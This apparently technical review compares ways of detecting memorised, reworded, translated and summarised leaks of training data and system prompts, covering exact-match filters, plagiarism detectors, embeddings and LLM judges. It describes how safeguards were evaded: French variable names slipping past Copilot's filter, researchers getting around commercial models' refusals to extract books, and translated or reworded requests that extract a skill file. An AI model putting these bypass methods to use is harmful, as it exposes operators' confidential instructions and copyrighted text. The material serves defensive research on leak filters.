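Ippolito and colleagues first tested a filter already in use. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, had an option to block suggestions that matched public code for about 150 characters. With the option on, Copilot stopped partway through a famous function from the video game Quake. When the researchers supplied the beginning of the function with French variable names, Copilot completed the whole function with French names. The code followed the original almost line by line but was no longer an exact match.

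Copilot's output also got past the filter when the prompt didn't ask for a different style. Given ordinary passages that occur many times in public data, Copilot sometimes continued them with changed capitals, small mistakes or different spacing. Normalising the text before comparing it would remove the differences in capitals and spacing, but a filter would need to compare the structure of the code to catch the French names.

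The researchers then tested MemFree on GPT-Neo, a family of open models trained on a public dataset called the Pile. They gave the models the first 50 tokens of passages from the Pile and compared the next 50 tokens the models generated with the original text using BLEU, an overlap score based on shared n-grams. MemFree made the outputs less similar to the originals, but the average BLEU score was still around 0.6 at every model size. In the worst remaining cases, many of which were lists of numbers, the filter had changed only about one token in ten.

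They also measured how much an exact-match test misses when there is no filter. Counting any continuation with a BLEU score above 0.75 as memorised gave up to twice as many cases as counting only exact copies. They chose that cut-off by looking at examples, and they warn that it may count too many cases or too few. Some of the test passages appear very often in the Pile, so ordinary answers would contain less memorised text.

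This is good evidence that exact filters miss lightly edited copies. It is weaker evidence about paraphrases, because BLEU also depends on shared wording and would give a thorough paraphrase a low score.

### Near-copies, from passages to whole books

Later work has measured near-copies more precisely. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) calculates the probability that a model will continue a training passage with at most five changes in 50 tokens, and counts the passage as extractable if that probability is at least 0.1%.

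The usual test for memorisation takes a model's single most predictable continuation and requires an exact match. By this test, 0.61% of a sample of Wikipedia passages were extractable from OLMo 2 32B, an open model. Allowing near-copies raised the rate to 1.62%, and also considering other likely continuations raised it to 2.57%. The rates stayed near zero on articles written after the model's training, so chance matches can't explain the increase.

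Llama 2 70B had 4,324 extractable passages from *The Great Gatsby*, of which 1,606 (37%) qualified only as near-copies. For the 7B version, the figure was 76 of 240 (32%). The larger model therefore had far more near-copies, but their share was only slightly higher. The changes were typically small, such as an extra space after a dash. A filter that looked for shared 10-grams would catch any near-copy with four or fewer changes, provided its index included the passage. The figures therefore show what exact 50-token tests miss, not what an n-gram filter would miss.

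Commercial models have extra protections, including output filters. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract 13 books from four such models in August and September 2025. They gave the model a book's opening words, then repeatedly asked it to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, but the other two did so only after the researchers found a way around their refusals.

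A book-length output is never a perfect copy, so the researchers devised a score called *near-verbatim recall*:

1. Find runs of words that the output and the book share in the same order.
2. Join runs that are no more than two words apart, and discard any result shorter than 20 words.
3. Join what remains across gaps of up to ten words, and discard anything with fewer than 100 matching words.
4. Divide the number of matching words left by the number of words in the book.

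The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest near-verbatim passage | Refused at first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | Yes |

The settings differed between models, so the table is not a ranking. Most of the other attempts recovered 10% of a book or less, but even 4.0% of this book is about 3,200 words. All four models failed to continue a control novel published after their training. Gemini's service sometimes returned an empty answer with a notice about reciting copyrighted material, but the researchers found settings that made this less frequent. Newer models have replaced these four, but the results show that filters in commercial products can let through thousands of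 words of nearly exact text.

Near-verbatim recall does not count passages in the wrong order, matches too short to reach 100 words, or almost any rewording. GPT-4.1 scored exactly 0% on *A Game of Thrones*, although its output retold the opening scene with the book's own characters. The book has "A shadow emerged from the dark of the wood", and the output has "A shadow emerged from the trees", which shares only the first five words. Ahmed and colleagues explicitly exclude such retellings from extraction. They noticed them from every model and for every book, but did not measure how often they occurred.

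A lower minimum length would include more of this text, but also many coincidental matches. Cooper, who also worked on the study of commercial models, makes this criticism of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which counts shared runs of just five words and reports that models with extra training can reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. According to Cooper, the researchers compared each book with roughly 100 times its length in generated text and counted a single match everywhere the phrase occurred in the book. Their prompts also contained detailed summaries, which could have supplied some of the wording. Cooper accepts that the paper's longest matches, of hundreds of words, are real extraction.

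The measure with a 100-word minimum gives strong evidence of memorisation but misses a retold chapter, while the one with a five-word minimum counts even phrases that any fluent writer might produce.

### Plots, characters and facts

*CopyBench* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2024) measured retellings by their content instead. The researchers gave models the beginning of a story based on an event in one of 118 copyrighted novels and asked for an original continuation. A language model then checked the continuation against a list of about 20 events from the novel, and software searched the continuation for the characters' names. The researchers counted a continuation as copying if it reused more than five events or more than three characters whose names were not in the prompt. In a separate test, they counted near-exact copies, defined as those with a ROUGE-L score above 0.8.

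They also tried several remedies, including MemFree. The results for Llama 3 70B show how narrow its effect is.

| Version of Llama 3 70B | Near-exact copies | Reused events | Reused characters | Score on factual questions (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% | 40.0 |
| With an instruction not to copy | 11.0% | 5.9% | 15.0% | 39.9 |
| With MemFree | 0.6% | 7.2% | 15.5% | 40.0 |
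| Version trained to follow instructions | 0.2% | 1.2% | 4.2% | 30.2 |

MemFree removed 94% of the near-exact copying but had practically no effect on the reuse of events or characters. The version with further training reused far fewer of both, though it also answered fewer factual questions about the books correctly. In Mixtral 8x7B, however, such training raised the reuse of events from 1.3% to 2.0%, while reducing near-exact copying from 1.0% to 0.1%.

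Compared with human annotators, the event checker had a recall of 0.87 but a precision of only 0.68, so about a third of the events it reported were not in the story. The name search was much more precise, at 0.93. Other tools score plots more finely. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) describes one from 2024 whose scores for plot and character correlated with human ratings at 0.72 to 0.85.

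The plot of a famous novel also appears in reviews, study guides and encyclopaedia articles, so a model could have learned it without memorising a sentence of the book. Reused events are therefore weaker evidence of a leak for a published novel than for an unpublished manuscript. Copyright law may still protect the plot, though it generally does not protect facts and ideas. A model that could never discuss a book's contents would also be much less useful.

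Suppressing exact copies may increase the number of reworded ones. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) reports on suppressing exact copies inside the model rather than with a filter. In Pythia-2.8B, weak suppression reduced exact copying, but the share of other outputs close in meaning to the original rose from 30.7% to 35.6%. Some exact copies presumably became near-copies. Outputs counted as close in meaning if their embedding similarity to the original was above 0.8, a test that can't distinguish a leak from a legitimate answer on the same subject.

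### Searching a whole collection for reworded text

Lee, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Plagiarize?*, applied a plagiarism detector to the outputs of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. For each output, a search engine picked the ten most similar documents from over eight million in a reconstruction of the training data. The software that won PAN's 2014 competition then compared the output with each of the ten to find matching passages.

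That software did worse on GPT-2's text than its competition scores suggested. In a hand check of 200 results, only 51% of the passages it labelled as paraphrases really were. Some of the mislabelled passages were copies with one character changed, and others differed in a date or a number. Lee and colleagues added a paraphrase classifier and required names and figures to match, which raised precision for paraphrases to 88%.

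They found 1,193 different reused passages. The table breaks these down and shows how the improved detector performed on two labelled collections, one from PAN and one for GPT plagiarism.

| Type of reuse | Passages found | Precision, PAN | Recall, PAN | Precision, GPT | Recall, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | 388 | 0.995 | 0.986 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Paraphrase | 507 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
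| Summary or expansion | 298 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.99 | 0.30 |

Two thirds of the passages were reworded, so a filter for exact copies would have missed most of what this detector found. The true proportion is uncertain, because a verbatim match had to be at least 256 characters long, while the other types needed only 150. The count of 298 summaries is especially rough. Precision for summaries was 0.62 in the hand check, so the count could include more than 100 false matches, and it could also leave out several hundred real cases. Precision for summaries was 0.99 on the GPT collection, but that collection contains no unrelated pairs, so the figure only shows that the detector rarely confused summaries with the other types.

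The search step may also miss the source of a heavily reworded passage, because it ranks documents by shared words. In one test, retrieving 30 documents instead of five raised the plagiarism rate only from 1.46% to 1.54%, but the missing sources could rank much lower.

Some verbatim copies came from text that appeared only once or twice in the training data. An index restricted to frequent n-grams, like MemFree's, would have missed those copies.

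Embeddings can replace both the search and the comparison. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses them to look for the examples that taught OLMo 2 13B to follow instructions. One of the model's outputs repeats a maths problem from this data but changes the wrong multiple-choice answers. Its embedding similarity to the original is 0.986, but its similarity by character edits is 0.699, below the usual cut-off of 0.9. The researchers estimate that string matching would undercount the extractable data by at least a factor of ten.

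That estimate depends on an embedding similarity threshold of 0.95, chosen by inspecting examples. Maths problems of a common type resemble one another, so a high similarity need not mean that the model memorised a particular one. Even so, a smaller model trained on about 930,000 extracted examples did roughly as well on most benchmarks as one trained on the original data, though it did noticeably worse on one of the two mathematics tests and on following precise instructions. For a developer whose advantage lies in its training data, a paraphrased leak would do much the same damage as a verbatim one.

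### When the training data contains reworded test questions

Developers face the same matching problem in reverse when they test a model. If the training data includes the test questions, a good score may reflect memory rather than ability. *Decontamination* means searching the training data for n-grams from the test and deleting the documents that match.

Suppose a test asks, "Tom buys 4 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 9. How many pencils are left?" A website might phrase it as "After handing out 9 pencils from 4 boxes of 12, how many does Tom still have?" Both answers are 39, but the longest run of words the two questions share is "4 boxes of 12". A search for shared 8-grams would leave the website's version in the training data, while a search for shared 4-grams would delete a great many harmless documents.

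Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, looked for signs of benchmark contamination in 31 models. At five points in the text of each maths problem and its answer, they gave the model the text so far and asked it to predict the next five tokens. Qwen-1.8B, a small model from Alibaba, predicted all five sequences correctly for 25 problems in the test set of MATH, a collection of competition problems. It did the same for 67 problems in MATH's training set and 223 in the training set of GSM8K, a collection of school-level problems. Developers may legitimately train on the training sets, but not on the test set.

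These are cases of exact recall, so they don't show how many reworded questions decontamination misses. The method is likely to miss reworded questions too, because it relies on models predicting the original wording better than a paraphrase. In Xu and colleagues' worked example, a model predicts 38.5% of the 5-grams in the original problems and 21.5% in reworded versions. A model trained only on a paraphrase could show little or no such gap. They recognise that paraphrased training data makes detection harder, and suggest scoring the predictions with ROUGE-L or edit distance instead of requiring exact matches.

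### Signals planted before training

An author can also prepare a text before publishing it, so that it leaves a detectable trace in any model trained on it. *SIGIL* (Weinberg, 2026) proposes doing this by adding canaries, which can be rare words, unusual phrases or distinctive claims. A claim, such as a statement that experts favour a particular technique, could survive if someone rewords the document before training on it.

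The author later gives a suspect model queries related to the canaries and matching control queries. If a statistical test shows that the model assigns clearly higher probabilities to the canary queries, the author concludes that its training data included the documents.

Weinberg measures success with the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen model trained on the documents scores higher than a randomly chosen model that was not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. SIGIL's AUC was 0.902 without a defence and 0.864 after complete paraphrasing. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of models not trained on the documents, it identified 55.7% of the trained models without paraphrasing and 50.0% with it.

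Weinberg produced those results with a simulator and did not train or query any language models. The simulator adds a preset boost to the scores of "trained" models. Part of that boost depends on the model's size and the kind of canary, but not on how many canaries are in the data. This may help explain why paraphrasing made so little difference. The AUC of 0.864 is therefore a prediction that still needs to be tested on real models.

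*Hubble* (2025) inserted one of two paraphrases of a sentence into the training data, then checked which version the model gave a higher probability. Models began to favour the inserted version after as few as four copies. This is some evidence that a small planted signal can leave a trace in real training, but the trace is a preference for particular wording. If someone paraphrased the text before training, the model might favour the new wording instead, and only a signal carried by the meaning would remain.

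A planted signal, if reliable, could help a publisher show that a company had trained on its books without permission. It still could not establish that a particular answer had leaked a passage from them, which is what an output filter has to detect. A model can test positive for the signal without ever reproducing a protected sentence for a user.

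## Do meaning-based plagiarism detectors close the gap?

To catch reworded copying, plagiarism researchers began comparing what two texts mean as well as which words they share. Their newer detectors find far more paraphrases than n-gram matching, but they also raise false alarms when two texts are about the same subject, as a bot's prompt and its ordinary answers usually are. Most of the evidence comes from scientific papers and other long documents, while a leaked secret may be a single sentence.

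### From a collection to a matching passage

Most plagiarism detectors work in four steps:

1. They search a large collection for a few documents that the suspicious text may have copied. Researchers call this *candidate retrieval*.
2. They compare the suspicious text with each of these documents and look for *seeds*, which are small matches such as a shared phrase or two sentences with similar meanings.
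3. They extend each seed in both directions, or join seeds that lie close together, to mark a whole passage.
4. They discard passages that are too short or match too weakly.

A plagiarism detector can combine several weak matches into a stronger one. *Detecting Cross-Language Plagiarism using Open Knowledge Graphs* (Stegmüller, Ruas and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector that compares overlapping fragments of six sentences, merges neighbouring fragments that match neighbouring parts of the source, and adds their scores together. It reports a merged passage only if the total is above a threshold. An answer that restates ten rules from a system prompt in order can therefore reach the threshold even if no single pair of sentences matches closely, but an answer that restates only one rule has no other matches to raise its score.

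An operator with one system prompt can skip candidate retrieval. Retrieval matters more to an operator with thousands of supplied documents, or to a developer checking answers against training data.

### Matching synonyms and meanings

A detector can find seeds by using a thesaurus to replace each word with the concept it stands for. Without its grammatical words, the refund rule ("Never offer a refund above 50 dollars without approval from a manager") has six concepts: offer, refund, 50, dollar, approval and manager. The light edit keeps all six, the paraphrase five and the summary four. The French translation also has all six, if a bilingual dictionary links "accord" to approval and "responsable" to manager. The harmless offer of 20 dollars has three. A threshold of four concepts flags every reworded leak in the example and passes the harmless offer, which none of the overlap detectors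 could do.

The same threshold would wrongly flag a different harmless answer, such as the bot telling a customer, "A manager has given approval for your refund of 50 dollars." That sentence contains five of the six concepts, as many as the paraphrase, but it doesn't state the rule. Because the detector drops "never" and "without" as grammatical words, a rule with the opposite meaning would also match perfectly.

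Embeddings don't need a thesaurus. A model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, often several hundred, and sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Suppose there were only three numbers, for how much a sentence concerns refunds, approval and a customer's order. With invented values, three of the example sentences might look like this:

- Refund rule: (4, 3, 0)
- Paraphrase: (3, 4, 0)
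- Harmless offer: (4, 0, 3)

To calculate cosine similarity, the software multiplies the numbers in matching positions, adds the products, and divides the sum by the product of the two vectors' lengths. Each vector here has a length of 5, the square root of 4² + 3².

- Rule and paraphrase: (4×3 + 3×4 + 0×0) / (5×5) = 0.96
- Rule and harmless offer: (4×4 + 3×0 + 0×3) / (5×5) = 0.64

A threshold of 0.8 would separate them. But the message about the manager's approval also concerns refunds and approval, so its vector would lie close to the rule's. Real embeddings have the same problem, although their numbers have no such neat labels. A sentence about the rule's subject can score nearly as high as one that reveals the rule.

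### The 2025 PAN competition

PAN revived its plagiarism task in 2025 with text reworded by language models. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025* (Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 78,038 pairs of scientific papers. The organisers paired each source paper with a similar one. In 54,173 pairs, they replaced some of the second paper's paragraphs with paraphrases of paragraphs from the source. In another 18,939, they had a model reword some of the second paper's own paragraphs without using the source. They left the remaining 4,926 pairs unchanged.

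Llama 3.3 70B, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and Mistral 7B reworded the paragraphs. For 60% of the paragraphs, the organisers used a simple prompt asking for a paraphrase. For 30%, they asked the model to restructure the sentences and avoid shared wording. For the other 10%, they asked for a complete rephrasing and supplied the preceding paragraph so that the new text would fit its surroundings. Almost every system detected more of the text from the simple prompt than from the other two. Most also did best on Mistral's text, probably because Mistral, the smallest model, paraphrased least well.

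The table shows recall and precision on this collection and on PAN's 2012 collection. Both measures give longer passages more weight.

| System and what it compares | Recall, 2025 | Precision, 2025 | Recall, 2012 | Precision, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 baseline: n-grams | 0.08 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| Linq: paragraph embeddings | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2: paragraph embeddings | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.04 |
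| Llama 3.3: paragraph embeddings | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| foshan-university: sentence embeddings | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| yukino: averaged word vectors | 0.50 | 0.48 | – | – |
| chi-zi-zhi-xin-dui: several sentence measures | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| jrluo: word overlap, then a classifier | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.98 |

Linq, an embedding model built for searching text, found ten times as much of the copied text as the n-gram baseline, with almost the same precision. The organisers added it after the competition, and it beat all four entries overall. An overlap check can cancel the benefit of a better check that runs after it. The jrluo entry discarded sentence pairs with few shared words before running its classifier, and the organisers suspect that this aggressive filtering caused its low recall.

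The embedding systems scored poorly in the 2012 results for different reasons. The organisers had set the baselines' thresholds on the new data, and they admit that splitting text into paragraphs didn't suit the old collection. Linq found more of the old plagiarism than the n-gram baseline, but its plagdet score was lower (0.17 against 0.29), largely because it marked each passage in about eight pieces. Without the penalty for splitting passages, Linq's F1 would be 0.55 and the baseline's 0.52. An output filter needs only one detection, so for that purpose the two are about equal on the old collection. The Foshan and chi-zi-zhi-xin-dui entries scored poorly because they found 3% or less of the copied text.

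No system in the table is precise enough to block answers automatically. With Linq, about 42% of the marked text in the 2025 collection was not plagiarism. Even the n-gram baseline's precision fell from 0.99 on the older collection to 0.59 on the 2025 one, probably because papers on similar subjects share stock phrases, while the older collection often paired unrelated documents.

### False alarms on the same subject

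The paragraphs that a model reworded without using the source are a useful test, because a detector should not flag them. The embedding baselines built on Qwen2 and Llama flagged a larger share of these paragraphs than of the plagiarised ones, and Llama's rate was twice as high. Greiner-Petter and colleagues warn that such flags could become false accusations, and that a flag from either baseline is more likely to be wrong than right. The precision figures support this warning, since only 23% of the text marked by the Llama baseline was plagiarised. The flagging rates alone don't establish it, because the likelihood that a flag is wrong also depends on how many paragraphs of each kind there are.

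The organisers say this happened because they had deliberately chosen papers with similar content, so even unrelated paragraphs had similar embeddings. The competitors' entries flagged a smaller share of the reworded paragraphs than of the plagiarised ones, so some choices of model and threshold separate the two better than others.

*Beyond Representational Similarity* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used 6,791 pairs from the 2025 collection to study the simpler question of whether the second paper in each pair reuses anything from the first.

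| Method | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character n-grams | 96.0% | 85.5% | 38.6% |
| BM25 (shared words, weighted by rarity) | 95.4% | 74.8% | 75.9% |
| Linq embeddings | 95.0% | 77.3% | 66.0% |
| Guo and colleagues' method, with Llama 3.1 8B | 97.0% | 91.8% | 20.4% |

Precision is misleadingly high here because about 70% of the pairs contain plagiarism, so flagging every pair would give about 70% precision. The false positive rates are more informative. Linq flagged two thirds of the pairs without plagiarism. N-grams did better than embeddings on every measure.

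The 96% recall for n-grams here is for whole papers, whereas the 8% for the n-gram baseline in the competition is the share of copied text it found. A paper with dozens of paraphrased paragraphs will usually keep enough of the original phrases to look suspicious as a whole, even if most of its paragraphs contain none. N-grams can detect a single leaked sentence only if that sentence keeps some of the original wording.

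The method in the last row, *source-conditioned description-length gain*, measures how far the source helps a language model predict the suspicious text. The model reads the text twice, once alone and once after the source. For each token, the software calculates:

gain = log(probability with the source / probability without it)

Suppose the model gives "manager" a probability of 0.02 in the refund paraphrase alone, and 0.40 with the rule included. The gain is ln(0.40/0.02), or 3.0. For a word such as "a", the probability might rise only from 0.50 to 0.55, a gain of 0.1. The software averages either all the tokens' gains or only the highest ones, which gives a short copied part more weight. In a test on 300 pairs, the gain on copied text rose steadily as the researchers kept more of the real source, and stayed near zero on new text.

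The method also has trouble when two texts share a subject. Guo and colleagues tested it on pairs of news articles about the same event, which they treated as cases without reuse. It flagged 62.9% of the pairs when it used the average gain, but 0.125%, or two of the 1,600 test pairs, when it examined the whole distribution of gains. The lower rate is a good result only if that version still catches real reuse, because a detector that never flagged anything would score 0%.

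Leak detection has a difficulty that plagiarism detection doesn't. An innocent author may never have seen the source, but a bot writes every answer with the system prompt in its context. The prompt sets the subject, tone and format of the answers, so it should make even harmless ones more predictable. A large gain in predictability might show only that the bot was following its instructions.

### Searching sentence by sentence

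*Overview of PAN 2026* (Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026) calls the 2025 task unrealistic and says that simple embedding comparisons found the replaced paragraphs fairly easily. For 2026, the organisers had models write whole papers from two to four sources each, and asked teams to find those sources among 100,000 papers. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 200 generated papers.

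This time, a word-based search beat a meaning-based one. BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with a query, giving more weight to rare words. It put 57.7% of the true sources in its first ten results, against 44.5% for Linq, the meaning-based search. The organisers think this is because technical terms often remain after heavy paraphrasing. Their selection of papers also helped BM25, since they had favoured papers with recoverable traces of the sources. On 543 papers generated without this selection, BM25's lead almost disappeared (55.0% against 53.3%).

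The size of the text being compared made a bigger difference. The official Linq baseline compared whole documents. When Guo and colleagues compared single sentences with short sections of the sources, Linq found 84.4% of the sources in its first ten results, compared with 60.4% for BM25 with sentence queries. The winning team combined BM25 with embeddings and found 85.4%. It also tried queries of up to ten sentences and whole documents, but single sentences worked best. A sentence about one idea matches its source more clearly than a page about several, which is encouraging for detecting leaks of a single rule.

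The organisers also tried matching only the numbers, because models rarely change them when paraphrasing. This found just 17.0% of the sources, as many papers contain the same numbers. An operator has a narrower task, with only one prompt to check against. A filter could look for "50 dollars" in sentences that also resemble the refund rule, which would be much more selective than searching for the number alone.

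Krishna and colleagues proposed in 2023 that providers store their models' outputs and search them by meaning, to recognise a model's text even after someone paraphrased it. An operator who found a suspicious copy of its system prompt could search such a store for the conversation that leaked it. The search would come too late to stop the leak, and a match could be a harmless answer on the same subject, but it could help the operator work out when the leak happened and whether other users had obtained the same material.

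### Comparing texts in different languages

Commercial checkers have mostly not dealt with translation. Foltýnek and colleagues found near-zero scores, and none of the products in *A Survey of Plagiarism Detection Systems* (2022) could match a text with a source in another language. Those products' few apparent successes came from translations that were already online. Researchers have developed three main approaches to detecting translated text.

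The simplest way to compare texts in different languages is to translate one into the language of the other. A rough translation is enough if the software uses it only to find candidate matches. *Cross-Language Plagiarism Detection* describes a system that finds candidates this way with n-grams for up to 100 languages, then compares sentences using multilingual embeddings. Poor translation matters more when the wording has to match. Stegmüller and colleagues give a German sentence in which Google Translate turned three different terms into the same English word, "economics".

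Concept-based methods avoid translating whole texts. Avetisyan, Malajyan and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Method of Cross-Lingual Plagiarism Detection*, replace words in every language with shared concepts and search for those. They looked for the sources of 316 Russian documents in a collection that included 10,000 English Wikipedia articles. When they used only each word's most common meaning, 74.7% of the sources came first in the results, compared with 62.4% when they used every meaning. One source in ten was missing even from the first 50 results, so no later comparison could recover it.

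CL-OSA, the method developed by Stegmüller and colleagues, uses Wikidata, a public database of entities and the relations between them. It works as follows:

1. The software identifies the language and rough subject of a text, then reduces words to their basic forms.
2. It looks up every run of one to three words in Wikidata and uses the surrounding text to choose between possible meanings.
3. It adds broader categories with lower weights. An entity in the text has a weight of 1, and categories one, two and three steps above it have weights of 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16.
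4. It compares the resulting vectors by cosine similarity.

The broader categories allow for terms that don't match exactly. "General economics" in one language and "economics" in another both belong to "branch of science", so they increase the similarity even though they are different entities.

The table compares CL-OSA with three other methods on Spanish–English passages from PAN's 2011 collection. CL-KGA uses a different network of concepts, CL-VSM translates words with a statistical dictionary, and S2Net is a neural network that produces vectors for both languages.

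| Passages | CL-OSA recall | CL-KGA recall | CL-VSM recall | S2Net recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.474 | 0.558 | 0.517 | 0.440 |
| Machine translation | 0.485 | 0.595 | 0.553 | 0.471 |
| Machine translation reworded by hand | 0.349 | 0.124 | 0.088 | 0.067 |
| More than 5,000 characters | 0.240 | 0.398 | 0.391 | 0.368 |
| 700 to 5,000 characters | 0.204 | 0.225 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Fewer than 700 characters | 0.048 | 0.021 | 0.014 | 0.010 |

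Most of these methods failed on translations that had been reworded by hand. CL-OSA lost much less recall than the others, which suggests that comparing broad concepts can still work when rewording makes word-by-word translation fail. Many of the reworded passages were also short, which may explain part of the drop.

The rows for different lengths need more caution, because each method's overall recall is higher than its recall for any of the three lengths, and an average can't be higher than every group in it. The researchers must have calculated the length rows differently, perhaps by counting passages of other lengths as missed, so the 0.048 for CL-OSA doesn't mean that it finds only 5% of short passages. Stegmüller and colleagues do conclude that every method works better on longer passages, because there is more text to compare and more fragments to merge. Even their "short" group goes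 up to 700 characters, ten times the length of the refund rule.

Both concept-based methods have a more basic flaw for that rule, which is that they remove numbers before comparing texts. Changing the refund limit from 50 dollars to 500 would not change the score. An operator who adapted these methods would have to keep the numbers in.

Multilingual embeddings place sentences from different languages in the same vector space, without a dictionary or translation. *Rewrite the News* (Kuntur, Smirnova and colleagues, 2026) used them to find which foreign reports a Slovenian news agency had reused in its English articles. The study compared sentences from 1,037 articles with sentences published the same day, drawn from 237,551 articles in seven languages, and accepted any pair with a cosine similarity above 0.6.

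This produced 8,432 matches. In more than half of them, the agency had written its article before receiving the foreign one, so it could not have copied. Some of the remaining 4,004 are probably coincidences too, since two reports of the same event can resemble each other whichever arrived first. Timestamps would not help rule out coincidental matches when checking for leaks, because the system prompt always exists before the answer. The researchers also tested their approach on English pairs, some paraphrases and some not. The average similarity was above 0.7 for both groups, so their threshold could not separate them.

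Small errors of meaning cause similar problems. *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection* (2026) tested five embedding models on correct Greek translations of English sentences and on versions with minimal errors. It recommends using embeddings only alongside other measures. A difference as small as a missing "never" may decide whether an answer has revealed a confidential rule.

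### Aligning a summary with a longer text

Summaries are hard to match because one sentence may condense a whole paragraph. GNAT, an alignment tool from Pial and Skiena, addresses this because it can compare a summary sentence with a sentence, a paragraph or a larger section of the source. Its embedding version had by far the best results on PAN's 2013 summaries.

GNAT first calculates the cosine similarity of each pair of units, then checks how unusual that similarity is. In 100 million random pairs of paragraphs, the average similarity was 0.097 and the standard deviation 0.099. By default, a pair counts in favour of a match only if its similarity is at least three standard deviations above the average, or about 0.39. GNAT converts the result to a score between −1 and 1 and gives unrelated pairs negative scores.

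It then uses the Smith-Waterman algorithm, which biologists developed for comparing DNA and proteins, to find the best sequence of matches. The software fills in a grid with one cell for each pair of units. If S is the score for units i and j, and g is a negative penalty for skipping a unit, the value in each cell is:

H(i, j) = the highest of H(i−1, j−1) + S, H(i−1, j) + g, H(i, j−1) + g, and 0

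The zero allows a new match to start anywhere, so unrelated text before a leak doesn't lower its score. For example, an answer might cover the first and third rules of a prompt but leave out the second. If the two matches score 0.6 and 0.5 and skipping a rule subtracts 0.2, the total is 0.9. GNAT also applies a smaller penalty for continuing a gap than for starting one, because a summary often leaves out several neighbouring sentences.

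Pial and Skiena tested the effect of unit size by trying to match each of 464 summaries of novels with the right book out of 50. With embeddings, the right book came first for 85.8% of summaries when they compared summary sentences with book sentences, and for 90.6% when they compared them with large sections of the book. With Jaccard similarity, the same change lowered the figure from 78.2% to 21.4%. Jaccard similarity stays low when one text is much longer than the other, as with a short secret in a long answer.

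For a leak filter, this suggests comparing each sentence of an answer with both the individual rules and the sections of a prompt, because a sentence like "Refunds over 50 dollars need approval" may summarise one rule or a five-sentence refund policy. The order of matches also helps if an answer summarises a long prompt from beginning to end, but not if it reveals only one rule.

### What works for a single sentence

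Sentence embeddings, concept matching and translation can all work on a 12-word rule, because none of them needs a long passage. They also need less computation and are easier to adapt when the operator knows the secret. The operator can calculate the prompt's embeddings once, list its important numbers and names, and translate its most sensitive rules in advance. Joining seeds, aligning sequences and comparing whole documents are useful for leaks of long prompts or supplied documents, where several weak matches can add up to stronger evidence.

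But comparing short units creates many chances for a false match. A prompt with 40 sentences and an answer with ten produce 400 pairs. GNAT's default threshold is three standard deviations above the average, and about 0.13% of values in a normal distribution are higher than that. If the pairs were independent, a harmless answer would have a 42% chance of producing at least one match, even if its sentences were on subjects unrelated to the prompt's. An operator would need to measure the usual similarity between the prompt and the bot's harmless answers, then set a much stricter threshold for one matching sentence than for several in a row.

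## Can an embedding filter or an LLM judge catch reworded leaks?

An operator who has the secret can compare its meaning with that of an answer in two ways. An embedding filter blocks the answer if the cosine similarity between the two texts' embeddings is above a threshold. An LLM judge reads both texts and estimates how much of the secret the answer reveals. Wang and colleagues' study of stolen skill files offers the most direct comparison, because they scored the same translated and reworded leaks both ways.

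### Four scores for the same leak

The main target was *find-skills*, a published skill file of 142 lines and about 837 words. It tells an agent how to help users find and install other skills, including which commands to run, how to judge whether a skill is trustworthy, and what to do if nothing suitable exists. The researchers sent 120 extraction queries, ten in each of 12 styles, to agents running on five models: DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax-M2.7, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They compared each answer with the file using four measures: exact match, ROUGE-L, cosine similarity between embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, and a *leakage ratio*, which is GPT-5.4's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how much of the file the answer reveals.

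The researchers also requested the whole file in Chinese or in reworded English. For each kind of request, 11 of the 12 query styles produced no exact matches. The table gives the other three scores as ranges of the averages for the 12 styles. The last row is from a test where the researchers had added detailed instructions not to disclose the file.

| Answers | ROUGE-L | Cosine similarity | Judge's leakage ratio |
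|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests, average of five models | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Reworded in English | 0.58–0.79 | 0.90–0.96 | 0.85–0.95 |
| Translated into Chinese | 0.17–0.23 | 0.28–0.39 | 0.91–0.96 |
| GPT-5 with instructions not to disclose | 0.07–0.14 | 0.63–0.77 | 0.09–0.35 |

The judge rated the Chinese translations as almost complete leaks, but their cosine similarity was about half that of GPT-5's guarded answers, which revealed little. A cosine threshold low enough to catch the translations would also block those guarded answers, and probably most other English answers about finding skills. The embedding model seems to place texts partly by language, so a complete translation can score lower than an English text that shares little of the content.

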